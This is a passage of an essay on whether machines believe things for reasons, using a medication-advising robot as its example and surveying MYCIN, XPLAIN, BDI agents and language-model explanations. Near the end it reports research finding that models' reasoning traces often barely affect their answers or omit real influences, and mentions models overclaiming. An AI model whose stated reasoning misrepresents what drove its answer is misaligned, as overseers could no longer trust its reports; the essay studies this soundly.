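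A body might also help the robot meet Davidson's requirement, because he tied the idea of truth to communication about a shared world. The robot and Ana can look at the same tablet, disagree about what it is and check the packet. A chatbot that only exchanges text with her has to rely on her report of what the packet says.

None of these changes affects Searle's argument. The man in the room could also follow rules for learning, changing numbers in his rulebook after each correction without knowing that they had anything to do with rashes. To change Searle's mind, the robot would need hardware with the causal powers of a brain, which cameras and training don't supply.

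Having a body also doesn't help a robot meet the consciousness requirement, unless a body helps to make a system conscious. Chalmers has suggested that engineers could add senses, a body, feedback loops and a global workspace to language models within about a decade, which would remove several of the current reasons to doubt that they are conscious. Other philosophers think that consciousness depends on the processes that keep a body alive. If they are right, and belief requires consciousness, the robot could correctly recognise allergic reactions for many years without believing that anyone had an allergy.

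## Believing for a reason

Even if the robot's states mean something to it, the reason it prints may have played no part in producing its advice. Williams distinguished between being able to defend a belief with evidence and holding the belief because of that evidence. Someone who holds a belief because of certain evidence would normally stop believing it if they lost that evidence.

Suppose two robots advise Ana not to take the amoxicillin, and both print "because Ana is allergic to penicillin". An engineer deletes the allergy from both robots' files, and Ana asks again. The first robot now tells her she may take the tablet. The second advises against every tablet and looks up a justification afterwards, so it still advises against this one, but now prints a warning about upset stomachs. Before the deletion, both robots could defend their advice by citing the allergy, but only the first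 gave the advice for that reason.

Williams compared this with memory. A man was lost in a park when he was five, and he can describe it now. If he knows about it only because his mother told him years later, he does not remember it. He remembers it only if he knows about it because he experienced it, although he might tell the story in the same words either way.

Some philosophers object that reasons can't be causes in this sense, because it would be a perpetual miracle if the laws of nature happened to give people the beliefs that their evidence supports. Williams replied that these aren't two separate facts that happen to match. A rational creature is just one whose beliefs often cause other beliefs that they support, and it would stop being rational if those causal links broke down. This reply is even easier to accept for a robot, because its programmers or its training set it up so that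 its beliefs cause others that they support.

### Checking what the advice rests on

Basing is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) lists four accounts. A belief may be based on a reason because the reason causes the belief, because the reason seems good to the believer, because the believer is disposed to give up the belief if they lose the reason, or because the believer would cite the reason if asked. The deleted-record test fits the first and third accounts. The fourth does not distinguish the two robots, since both cite the allergy.

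Deleting the entry for Ana's allergy may not show whether the robot's advice was based on it. A nurse who finds the allergy section of a chart blank may refuse to hand over an antibiotic until she knows more, and a well-designed robot might do the same. Its advice would then not change after the deletion, even though it had been based on the allergy. A better test would replace the entry with "Ana has no known allergies" and change nothing else.

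A second good reason can also make the first hard to detect. Suppose Ana's file says that her doctor has stopped all her antibiotics. Either this entry or the allergy would be enough to make the robot warn her, so if the engineer removes the allergy, the robot still warns Ana, just as the cautious robot does. To tell the robots apart, the engineer also has to remove the other cause of each robot's warning, which is the doctor's instruction for the first robot and the rule against every tablet for the cautious one.

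| What the engineer removes | Robot with two good reasons | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| The allergy | Still warns | Still warns |
| The other cause | Still warns | Stops warning |
| Both | Stops warning | Stops warning |

In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) gives a definition that fits this procedure. An intervention is a change to one factor that can affect the result only through that factor. For a belief to rest on a reason, the reason must be a direct cause, meaning that some intervention on it would change the belief while every other relevant factor stays fixed. It must also be an actual cause. To check this, an experimenter may first change the other causes in any way that leaves the belief in place while the reason is present, then see whether removing the reason removes the belief. Removing the doctor's instruction is such a change,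 because the robot still warns Ana. Removing the allergy as well then stops the warning. By contrast, removing the cautious robot's rule is enough to stop its warning.

McCain illustrates the two kinds of cause with a fire. Someone plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but a spark from faulty wiring sets the room on fire. The device is a direct cause in McCain's sense because, if the wiring had been sound, whether the room burned would have depended on whether the device worked. It is not an actual cause, because it did nothing to start this fire. A reason that a robot could have used but didn't is like the device.

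According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCain's definition has the odd result that a belief is based only on the last step of the reasoning behind it. Suppose the robot infers from Ana's penicillin allergy that she is allergic to amoxicillin, then infers from that and a further fact that she should avoid co-amoxiclav. On McCain's definition, the advice about co-amoxiclav depends on the penicillin allergy but is not based on it. The wider relation, dependence, is more useful to Ana because she needs to know which records, if wrong, would make the advice wrong.

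An engineer can easily run only half of the test on a language model. She can change Ana's allergy in the prompt, but "amoxicillin is a penicillin" is stored in the weights. When Slocum and colleagues edited facts in a model's weights, the edits often changed one consequence of a fact but not others. If the robot still warned Ana after such an edit, the engineer could not tell whether the advice had never depended on that fact or the edit had failed to remove it.

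### Reasons that work by accident

A reason can also cause a belief in the wrong way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops a cup of tea and scalds their leg. The belief that Sylvia is there helps cause the belief that their leg hurts, but is not evidence for that belief. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Robots can have deviant chains too. The allergy entry might make Ana's file one line too long for the robot's memory, and the overflow switch on a setting that makes the robot advise against every tablet. If the engineer deletes the entry, the file fits again and the warnings stop. The robot then passes the deleted-record test, even though Ana's allergy was not its reason for warning her. The engineer could detect this by changing the entry to "Ana is allergic to wasp venom", which has the same number of characters. The file would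 still overflow and the robot would still warn Ana about amoxicillin, whereas a robot that had been using the content of the entry would stop.

That check catches one kind of accident, but philosophers want an account that excludes every kind. McCain counts only direct causes. The tea and the scald come between seeing Sylvia and believing that the leg hurts, so the first belief is not a direct cause of the second. But an ordinary inference in a robot also passes through thousands of steps in its processor, and if every step counted as a factor, no record would directly cause advice. McCain says that the relevant factors are mostly mental states, such as beliefs, perceptions and desires. That is a usable guide for people, but applying it to a robot requires first deciding which of its states are mental, which is the question in dispute.

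John Turri instead requires the reason to cause the belief in a way that shows one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. This is easier to apply to a machine. The first robot handles other patients' allergies and other drug families in the same way, while the overflow affects whoever has the longest file. On Ru Ye's account, the reason must cause the belief because the believer thinks the reason supports it. The person with the scalded leg does not think that seeing Sylvia is evidence of pain.

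Some philosophers doubt that a reason has to cause the belief it supports. Keith Lehrer described a superstitious lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and, everyone thinks, an eighth. The lawyer reads in his cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he believes it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. He can see that the argument works, but the crimes are so horrible that it would never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone cause the lawyer's belief. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's example by also accepting reasons that, roughly, would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been missing. The cautious robot fails even this weaker test, because its warning stops once the engineer removes its rule.

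### Seeing that one thing supports another

Ye's proposal resembles a condition that the philosopher Paul Boghossian places on all inference. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) is interested in quick, ordinary reasoning. For example, he wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Under his Taking Condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw the conclusion because of that.

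Without such a condition, it is hard to distinguish reasoning from a mental habit. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and does so because of its content, so the habit would pass the wasp-venom test, but he has not inferred one from the other. Williams also noted that an irrational association sometimes leads people from one belief to another, and that they then cannot properly offer the first belief as their reason for the second.

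The Taking Condition threatens to lead to a regress, which Lewis Carroll was the first to describe. Suppose a nurse believes that Ana is allergic to penicillin and that amoxicillin is a penicillin. To conclude that Ana should avoid amoxicillin, she must also take these two facts to support that conclusion. If taking is a third belief, she has to combine it with the first two. That looks like another inference, which needs another act of taking, and so on without end. A similar problem arises if she inferred the third belief, because that inference also needed an act of taking.

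A robot's memory can hold the sentence "If a patient is allergic to a family of drugs, warn against every drug in it", but the sentence does nothing until a program applies it. Adding a second sentence about when to apply the first doesn't help, because a program would have to apply that one too. At some point the robot must go from one state to the next because of how it works, without consulting another sentence.

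Boghossian's answer is partly similar. He says that people come to take premises to support a conclusion through intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so they need no earlier inference. They also need no further inference to act on it, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left simply does so when it comes. In quick reasoning, Boghossian adds, people tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion.

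Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* similarly argues that a person can infer a conclusion without representing that the premises support it. *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* keeps the representation but holds that the inference itself constitutes it, so the representation doesn't have to come first. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that following a rule built into a system's architecture is enough for implicit taking, provided the system moves between mental representations of the right kind. The first robot could meet that standard if its records are such representations.

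Boghossian excludes machines because he wants an account of the kind of inference that thinkers can be responsible for, and people hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning, not the machine. He excludes animals and the human visual system for similar reasons. But he says he is stipulating which sense of "inference" interests him, and he accepts that a machine may move from one state to another because of the states' content. So even if the first robot does not infer in his sense, its advice still depends on the allergy in a way that the second robot's does not.

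### Commitments and entitlements

Some philosophers treat responsibility as part of belief as well as inference. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars placed human thought in a "space of reasons", in which people justify what they say and do. Brandom (2026), in *How to synthesize the traditions of pragmatism and analytical philosophy?*, credits Sellars with the idea that language is mainly a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom holds that people differ from other animals because they can entitle themselves to their commitments by giving reasons for them.

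Brandom's best-known example is a parrot whose trainer has taught it to squawk "That's red!" at red things. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (Brandom, 2015) points out that reliable responses of this kind are common. Iron, for example, rusts in wet places and not in dry ones. Unlike the parrot, a person who says "That's red" commits herself to other claims (such as that the thing has a colour), rules some out (such as that it is green all over), and is obliged to give a reason if somebody properly challenges her.

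From this Brandom makes a strong case that giving reasons is part of believing. Every belief has a content, and he holds that the content of a claim is its role in reasoning: what supports it, what follows from it and what it excludes. A state can have such a role only within a practice whose members treat some claims as reasons for or against others. A creature outside every such practice would therefore have no states with this kind of content, and so no beliefs. It must make sense to ask a believer for reasons, though a believer need not give one for every belief.

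Brandom describes the practice as scorekeeping. Each speaker keeps track of what everyone is committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. When someone makes a claim, a scorekeeper counts them as committed to whatever follows from it and entitled to whatever it is a good reason for. The scorekeeper then removes their entitlement to any claim incompatible with one of their commitments.

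Suppose the robot tells Ana's daughter that Ana is allergic to penicillin. The daughter knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so she also counts the robot as committed to the claim that Ana is allergic to amoxicillin, even if it has never drawn that conclusion. She presumes that the robot is entitled to its claim, as people normally presume of competent speakers. So she can repeat the claim to a pharmacist, and if he questions it, she can refer him to the robot instead of defending the claim herself.

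The daughter then reports that a clinic tested Ana last week and found no allergy. Because she has the clinic's letter, her challenge is proper and the robot owes her a reason. It answers that Ana's hospital file mentions a childhood rash after penicillin. The daughter replies that the clinic knew about the rash and tested Ana because of it. If the robot accepts the clinic's finding but still asserts that Ana is allergic, it is committed to two incompatible claims and entitled to neither. If it instead withdraws the claim that she is allergic and has no other reason for its warning about amoxicillin, it must withdraw the warning too, and the pharmacist can no longer rely on its word. If it repeats the warning the next day for the same reason, it claims an authority it no longer has.

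The rules require the robot to repair the conflict but don't specify how. Brandom's example is a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that a sample contains E. coli. A certain stain should not turn E. coli purple, but the sample turns purple. She may suspect the symptoms, the report of what the patient was exposed to, or the stain, and only further investigation will show which is at fault.

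This account also explains how someone can have inconsistent beliefs. People can make incompatible commitments, as when someone promises to spend all day at the office and also to drive a friend to the airport that afternoon. Similarly, a robot could be committed both to "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and to its denial, though it would then be entitled to neither. If beliefs are instead states defined by the behaviour they cause, it is hard to see how anybody could have two that cause incompatible behaviour.

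### Whether a language model undertakes commitments

A language model can produce all the robot's replies to the daughter. Recent writers disagree about whether that amounts to taking part. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that Brandom's account of meaning suits the way these models work. It adds that models trained only on text may fit a more extreme version of the theory, in which perception has no role. Models that also process images could fit Brandom's own version, in which people can make claims in response to what they see.

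Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a model's output leads people to keep score, but the model keeps no score and undertakes no commitments. People decide whether an answer is correct and what standing it has, and they answer for the consequences. In research Fenoglio considers, models accurately described tendencies they had picked up in training. He replies that this shows only a causal link between a model's states and its reports. Undertaking a commitment means being open to challenge and sanction by others, and bearing the consequences of losing an entitlement. In his view, no behaviour could show that a model is in this position, however capable it becomes. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, also concludes that sophisticated behaviour is not enough, because current models lack the required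 standing.

Fenoglio's criterion protects his view from any future experiment, but it also limits what we can learn from it about the machine. Two robots might work in exactly the same way, yet only one might have commitments because their hospitals treated them differently. The criterion also seems stricter than Brandom's own theory, which aims to describe a structure that is sufficient for a practice to count as giving and asking for reasons. If a hospital's robots challenged one another's records, withdrew claims they could not support and stopped relying on robots that were often wrong, their practice would seem to have at least part of that structure. Fenoglio discusses a simpler case, the conventions that sometimes arise when models interact, and replies that these are only stable patterns until people assess them.

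He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the required position. A hospital could already suspend a robot from advising on drugs after it gave an unsupported warning. Whether this would be a sanction or only a repair depends on whether the robot has anything at stake, which scorekeeping alone can't determine.

Others use Brandom's standard to assess what models write. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counts a model as overclaiming when it asserts something more strongly than its entitlements allow. A reader who takes the overclaim as settled will base later reasoning on a poorly supported claim, and nobody will hold the model to account. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies the standard to a single answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A single answer is a limited test, because commitments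 are supposed to last. A language model with no memory between conversations has no record in the next one of what it has withdrawn. Ana's robot could do better if it recorded the withdrawal in its file.

### Believing without giving reasons

The main problem with Brandom's view is that it denies beliefs, at least of the full human kind, to animals. In an example from Hilary Kornblith that Boghossian discusses, the piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. If experience shows that a particular animal is harmless, the plover stops pretending for that animal. A frog, by contrast, will keep snapping at lead pellets rolled past it. A natural explanation of the plover's behaviour is that it used to believe the animal was dangerous and no longer does, although it can't give anyone a reason. Boghossian denies that the plover infers in his sense, but it could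 still have beliefs. Brandom can answer that the bird has something simpler than belief, much as Williams thought animals had beliefs only in an impoverished sense. Brandom could then say the same about a robot that revises its records but never explains itself.

People often can't give their reasons either. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten how they learned it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes an imaginary bar that feeds its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. The customers come to believe that the bar sells hot pretzels because of messages they don't know they received. People also sometimes sincerely give reasons that did not influence them. These examples show that people can hold a belief for a reason they can't name. They are a weaker objection to Brandom, because the customers still know how to defend their belief. They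 could check the menu, and they would accept that they were wrong if the barman told them so.

A robot needs very little to print an explanation. A programmer could give the cautious robot one table with a reason for each tablet and another with a reply to each likely objection. Both tables are just more stored records, and adding them doesn't turn the robot's other records into beliefs. Brandom could agree, since such a robot is like a parrot with more phrases. Its limits would probably become obvious when the daughter mentioned the clinic's test. It might apologise, because the table contained an apology, but still warn Ana about amoxicillin the next morning.

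Challenging the robot with canned explanations changes neither its other claims nor what it does. A robot that never explained anything could still respond to the clinic's letter by removing the allergy from its records and putting amoxicillin back on the list of drugs it would fetch. This silent robot would have a better claim to believe things for reasons than the one with canned explanations, which counts strongly against treating explanation itself as essential.

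### Four ways an explanation could matter

An explanation could help make the robot a believer, but only if Brandom is right that a state has content only within a practice of giving and asking for reasons, and the robot belongs to such a practice. If Fenoglio is also right, someone must be able to hold the robot itself to account. Printing a single reason would not be enough, and a robot would not lose its beliefs because its loudspeaker broke. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept that plovers and young babies have no beliefs in the same sense.

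Explanations could instead be evidence of beliefs that the robot would have anyway. This requires the robot to be more likely to give the explanation if it has the belief than if it does not. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a robot's advice rests on the allergy record. If robots whose advice rests on the record cite it 90 per cent of the time, and other robots 30 per cent, then a citation raises the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If both kinds cite it equally often, the probability stays at 0.5. Researchers have to measure these rates separately for each kind of system. An explanation may also be good evidence of one thing and poor evidence of another. When the cautious robot cites the allergy, this shows that the allergy is in its file, but not that its advice rests on the allergy.

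Explaining could also change what a system believes, or why. This can happen only if the system produces the explanation before it answers, or keeps it where it can affect later answers, and then uses it. The models that Li and colleagues tested on coin tosses weighed the old evidence almost correctly once they wrote out the counts. An explanation could also give existing advice a new basis, which Boghossian counts as something inference can do. An engineer could test this on a cautious robot that runs on a language model. After the robot has written "because Ana is allergic to penicillin", the engineer removes its rule against every tablet but leaves the conversation in place. Suppose the robot still warns Ana, but stops when the engineer changes the allergy to wasp venom in both the file and the conversation. The explanation has then given the advice a basis that it lacked before.

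Finally, an explanation might add nothing to the case that the robot has a belief. This would be so if the robot produced the explanation by a separate process after settling on its advice, would print the same words whether or not it had the belief, and never used them again. The canned table fits this description. A manufacturer could remove it without changing the robot's advice or the strength of the case that the robot believes Ana is allergic.

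## Explanations read from a record of the reasoning

The robot with canned explanations goes wrong because it produces its advice in one way and its reasons in another. A program can avoid this by recording each step of its reasoning and printing the relevant part of the record when somebody asks for a reason. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, worked this way. It advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacteria, and took account of factors such as the patient's allergies.

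### MYCIN's rules and its two commands

Most of MYCIN's medical judgement was in rules that its builders had obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, the program concludes that it is Neisseria, a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion if the conditions are certain.

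When two rules supported the same conclusion, with certainty factors a and b, MYCIN combined them like this:

a + b × (1 − a)

Two rules with certainty factors of 0.4 and 0.6 give a combined certainty of 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The second rule removes 60 per cent of the doubt that the first left, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. In one consultation, the certainty that an organism was E. coli rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then to 0.74 as two more rules added support. But if two rules depend on the same evidence, the formula counts it twice.

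MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It tried the rules that could settle the goal. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a further goal, which MYCIN pursued with other rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded all this in a "history tree", which showed under each goal the goals that arose from it, the rules MYCIN had tried, and why any of them had failed.

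The WHY command moved up this tree and the HOW command moved down. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed the facts already established, including that the organism was gram-negative and rod-shaped, and printed the rule it was trying to apply. Under this rule, if the infection had not come from the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that often live in the gut. A second WHY brought up the next goal, which was to identify the organism. The doctor could then type HOW and the number of any fact on the list. For one fact, MYCIN named the rule that had established it, and for the staining result it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

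A doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion. Its explanation for ruling out streptococcus was that only Rule 033 could have led to streptococcus, and that this rule required a round organism, but this one was a rod. A doctor who suspected that the laboratory had misjudged the shape would know which entry to question.

These explanations were faithful by design because MYCIN printed the same rule that it had run. Its builders composed the rules from about 60 basic elements and gave each element a template for turning it into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this method with canned text, which can become false when a programmer changes the program without updating the text. A citation from MYCIN's history tree was therefore very strong evidence of what its advice was based on.

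When the programmers wrote the parts of MYCIN that answered questions, they built in their own understanding of how the program decided which rules to try. Those parts did not read the code that made the decision, so if somebody changed that code and forgot to change the explanations, MYCIN's account of why it had skipped a rule could be wrong.

### The blind test and the doctors' wishes

A faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning, so MYCIN's advice had to be tested separately. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a test they first published in 1979. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case, the researchers collected MYCIN's recommendation, the treatment the patient had received, and recommendations from seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions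 then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
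| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best of the five specialists by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better than the specialists. The results do suggest that its advice was about as good as theirs. Its score of 65 per cent partly reflects disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as had four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected its advice. The judges rated only the prescriptions, so MYCIN's explanations did not affect its score.

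Doctors nevertheless rated explanations above error-free diagnosis when researchers asked what they wanted from such programs. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report a survey of 146 physicians, first published in 1981. Their answers gave each possible feature a score from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions to the doctor came first, with an average of 1.42. Being available at any time and place scored 1.14, and showing an understanding of the program's own medical knowledge scored 0.99. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45.

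The low score for perfect diagnosis is understandable, since doctors don't expect it of human consultants either, and an explanation might help them catch a mistake. But the survey recorded what doctors asked for, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. The sample was also narrow. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 either taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby and had links to it. They were 41 per cent of those who had received the questionnaire by post.

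### What the rules left out

MYCIN could explain its decisions, but it was much worse at showing an understanding of its medical knowledge. William Clancey discovered the extent of this problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He described it in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), which was later edited and published as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

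One of MYCIN's rules prohibited prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN held no record of this, so a student who asked why the rule was right could get only the rule. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a seven-year-old's life, a doctor who knew the reason would accept the stained teeth. MYCIN could not compare the two harms because it had only the prohibition.

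Some of MYCIN's explanations described a rule accurately but still gave a false impression of the medicine. Clancey mentions a rule for patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. A student might infer that being over 17 was part of the evidence for the diagnosis, when the rule's author had included it only because children are rarely alcoholics. The order of MYCIN's questions could also depend only on the order in which people had typed in the rules. The certainty factors often combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment, but MYCIN had no record of this. MYCIN could identify E. coli, but its knowledge base did not state that E. coli is a bacterium.

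Clancey also reports a program that gave better explanations for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general account of infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it explained that organisms from an alcoholic's mouth and throat can get into the lungs, and that alcoholics have less resistance to infection. A student would learn more from this than from the rule alone. But as an account of MYCIN's reasoning it was a rationalisation, because MYCIN had gone from alcoholism to the diagnosis in a single step, without using these facts. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes such justifications as rationales written after the fact, which help people to interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

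Clancey found that physicians, too, were very often unable to explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. It would therefore be too strict to deny that MYCIN reached its conclusions for reasons just because it lacked the medical background. If a doctor had changed one of the facts it cited, the conclusion would often have changed too. MYCIN instead lacked something closer to what Boghossian requires for inference, that a thinker take the facts to support the conclusion. A physician who has forgotten why children should not have tetracycline can look up the reason and think again if it turns out to be mistaken, but MYCIN could not do this because it had no place to store the reason.

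### Keeping the rationale

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build a program that kept its rationale. He started with an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not much larger than the useful ones. In 1979 he had medical students and doctors try the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it wanted to reduce a dose temporarily. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. When a user asked the program why it needed the patient's calcium level, it could only reply that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such programs to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

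His solution, also called XPLAIN, was to have one program write the adviser and record how it did so. The writing program had medical facts, including that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis can all cause the same dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. It also had general principles, such as lowering the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that causes the same danger as the drug. It matched this principle against the facts and produced one step that lowered the digitalis dose for high calcium and another for low potassium.

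When the new adviser prompted for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", it could explain that low potassium and digitalis pose a common danger, and then explain the lower dose. If the user asked the same about calcium a moment later, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

This rationale had a better claim to be the real one than the account of infection added to MYCIN's rules, because it had helped to produce the adviser. If an engineer had removed the link between calcium and heart rhythm before the writing program ran, the program would not have produced the calcium step from that principle. But the finished adviser did not consult the medical facts again, so it would still lower the dose for high calcium if the engineer removed the link afterwards. The rationale explained why the adviser contained that step, but the adviser did not use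 the rationale to decide on a dose.

A system can therefore give a true account of which records it used without grasping the reason behind its rule. If it grasped the reason, it could make an exception where the reason did not apply, extend the rule to a new case, or drop the rule if the reason proved false. By that measure, the program that wrote the adviser came closer to grasping reasons than the adviser did. Swartout notes that most of the program's principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given the facts about that drug.

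### Citing a belief and a goal

MYCIN and the digitalis program gave advice but did not act on it. People usually explain a deliberate action by citing what the person who acted believed and wanted, and sometimes valued, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Belief-desire-intention agents store entries labelled as beliefs and desires, so they can explain an action by looking up the entries that led to it.

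Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, it gives six factors:

- its goal of getting kitchen coffee
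- its belief that it has a card of its own
- its belief that a staff card is available
- its belief that Ann is not in her office
- its preference for its own card over a colleague's
- its preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee

If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of these remain: it has its own card, and it prefers to use that one.

The agent finds these factors in a tree of its goals and the ways of achieving them. Goals above the action in the tree become the desires in the explanation. Conditions that made the action possible, or ruled out an alternative, become the beliefs. If the agent passed over an available option, that option appears in the explanation as less preferred. The agent infers this preference from its choice, so it would still cite a preference for kitchen coffee if it had picked between the kitchen and the shop at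 random. Winikoff notes that designers can allow a more precise answer by adding information about what makes one option better than another.

If Ana's robot worked this way, it could say that it took the tablet from her because it believed she was allergic to penicillin and had the goal of keeping her safe. This explanation would correctly identify the entries that led to the action, but it would not show whether the entry about her allergy is really a belief.

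In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied which explanations of this kind people find useful. They described a kitchen robot's unexpected actions to 33 volunteers from universities and other academic institutions. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding anything. Participants rated six explanations of each action from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

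Explanations that gave just the facts behind the action averaged 4.38, compared with 3.88 for a long list of the robot's current beliefs, 3.34 for a list of its intentions, and 1.59 for a bare statement of its overall goal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that people generally favour desires over beliefs in explanations, but leave out what the listener already knows. The users in these scenarios had given the robot its task, so they presumably knew the goal and lacked the belief. Participants wanted explanations mainly when the robot surprised them. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that they would ask for one.

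Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers to "why this instead of that?" and trusted the system more after reading them. But giving an explanation was not clearly better than giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse.

High ratings also don't show that people can recognise a faithful explanation. Participants in the kitchen study saw a still picture and read a description of what the robot did, so they couldn't compare the explanations with a record of its reasoning. They would presumably have rated the same sentences just as highly if the robot had made up its reasons afterwards.

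## Explanations written by language models

MYCIN could print the rule behind its advice because it kept a record of the rules it had tried, which a language model doesn't do. When Ana asks her robot why she should leave the tablet alone, the model writes a new piece of text that continues the conversation so far, including its own advice, using the same network that produced the advice. The reason it gives her may well match what led to the advice, since the network still has her file and the same weights, but no part of the program checks whether it does.

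A language model stores internal results for each word and uses them for later words, as Beckmann and Butlin pointed out, so some information about how it reached its advice could still be available when it explains the advice. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) therefore probably go too far in *From Plausible to Actionable* when they argue that models have no access to the processes that generate their output, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. The design allows accurate explanations but doesn't guarantee them, and only experiments can show how often a particular model gives one.

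### Reasons written before and after the answer

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to choose the next one, so a trace can help produce the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes causal faithfulness, which a trace has if the answer depends on it, from explanatory faithfulness, which any explanation has if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer.

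A trace can affect a robot's advice and still mislead. Suppose the robot writes "amoxicillin is a penicillin and Ana is allergic to penicillin, so no", and its advice changes when an engineer edits those words. This shows that the advice depends on the trace. But Ana's daughter may have said earlier in the conversation that she hates seeing her mother take pills. If that also pushed the robot towards "no", the trace leaves out part of the explanation.

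Some reasoning traces have little effect on the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or added mistakes to the traces of Claude models, and found that the models could often still reach the right answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning.

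### Influence and mention

An engineer can test whether the robot's advice depends on Ana's allergy by deleting the allergy from the file. To test the robot's explanation as well, she has to check whether it mentions the allergy.

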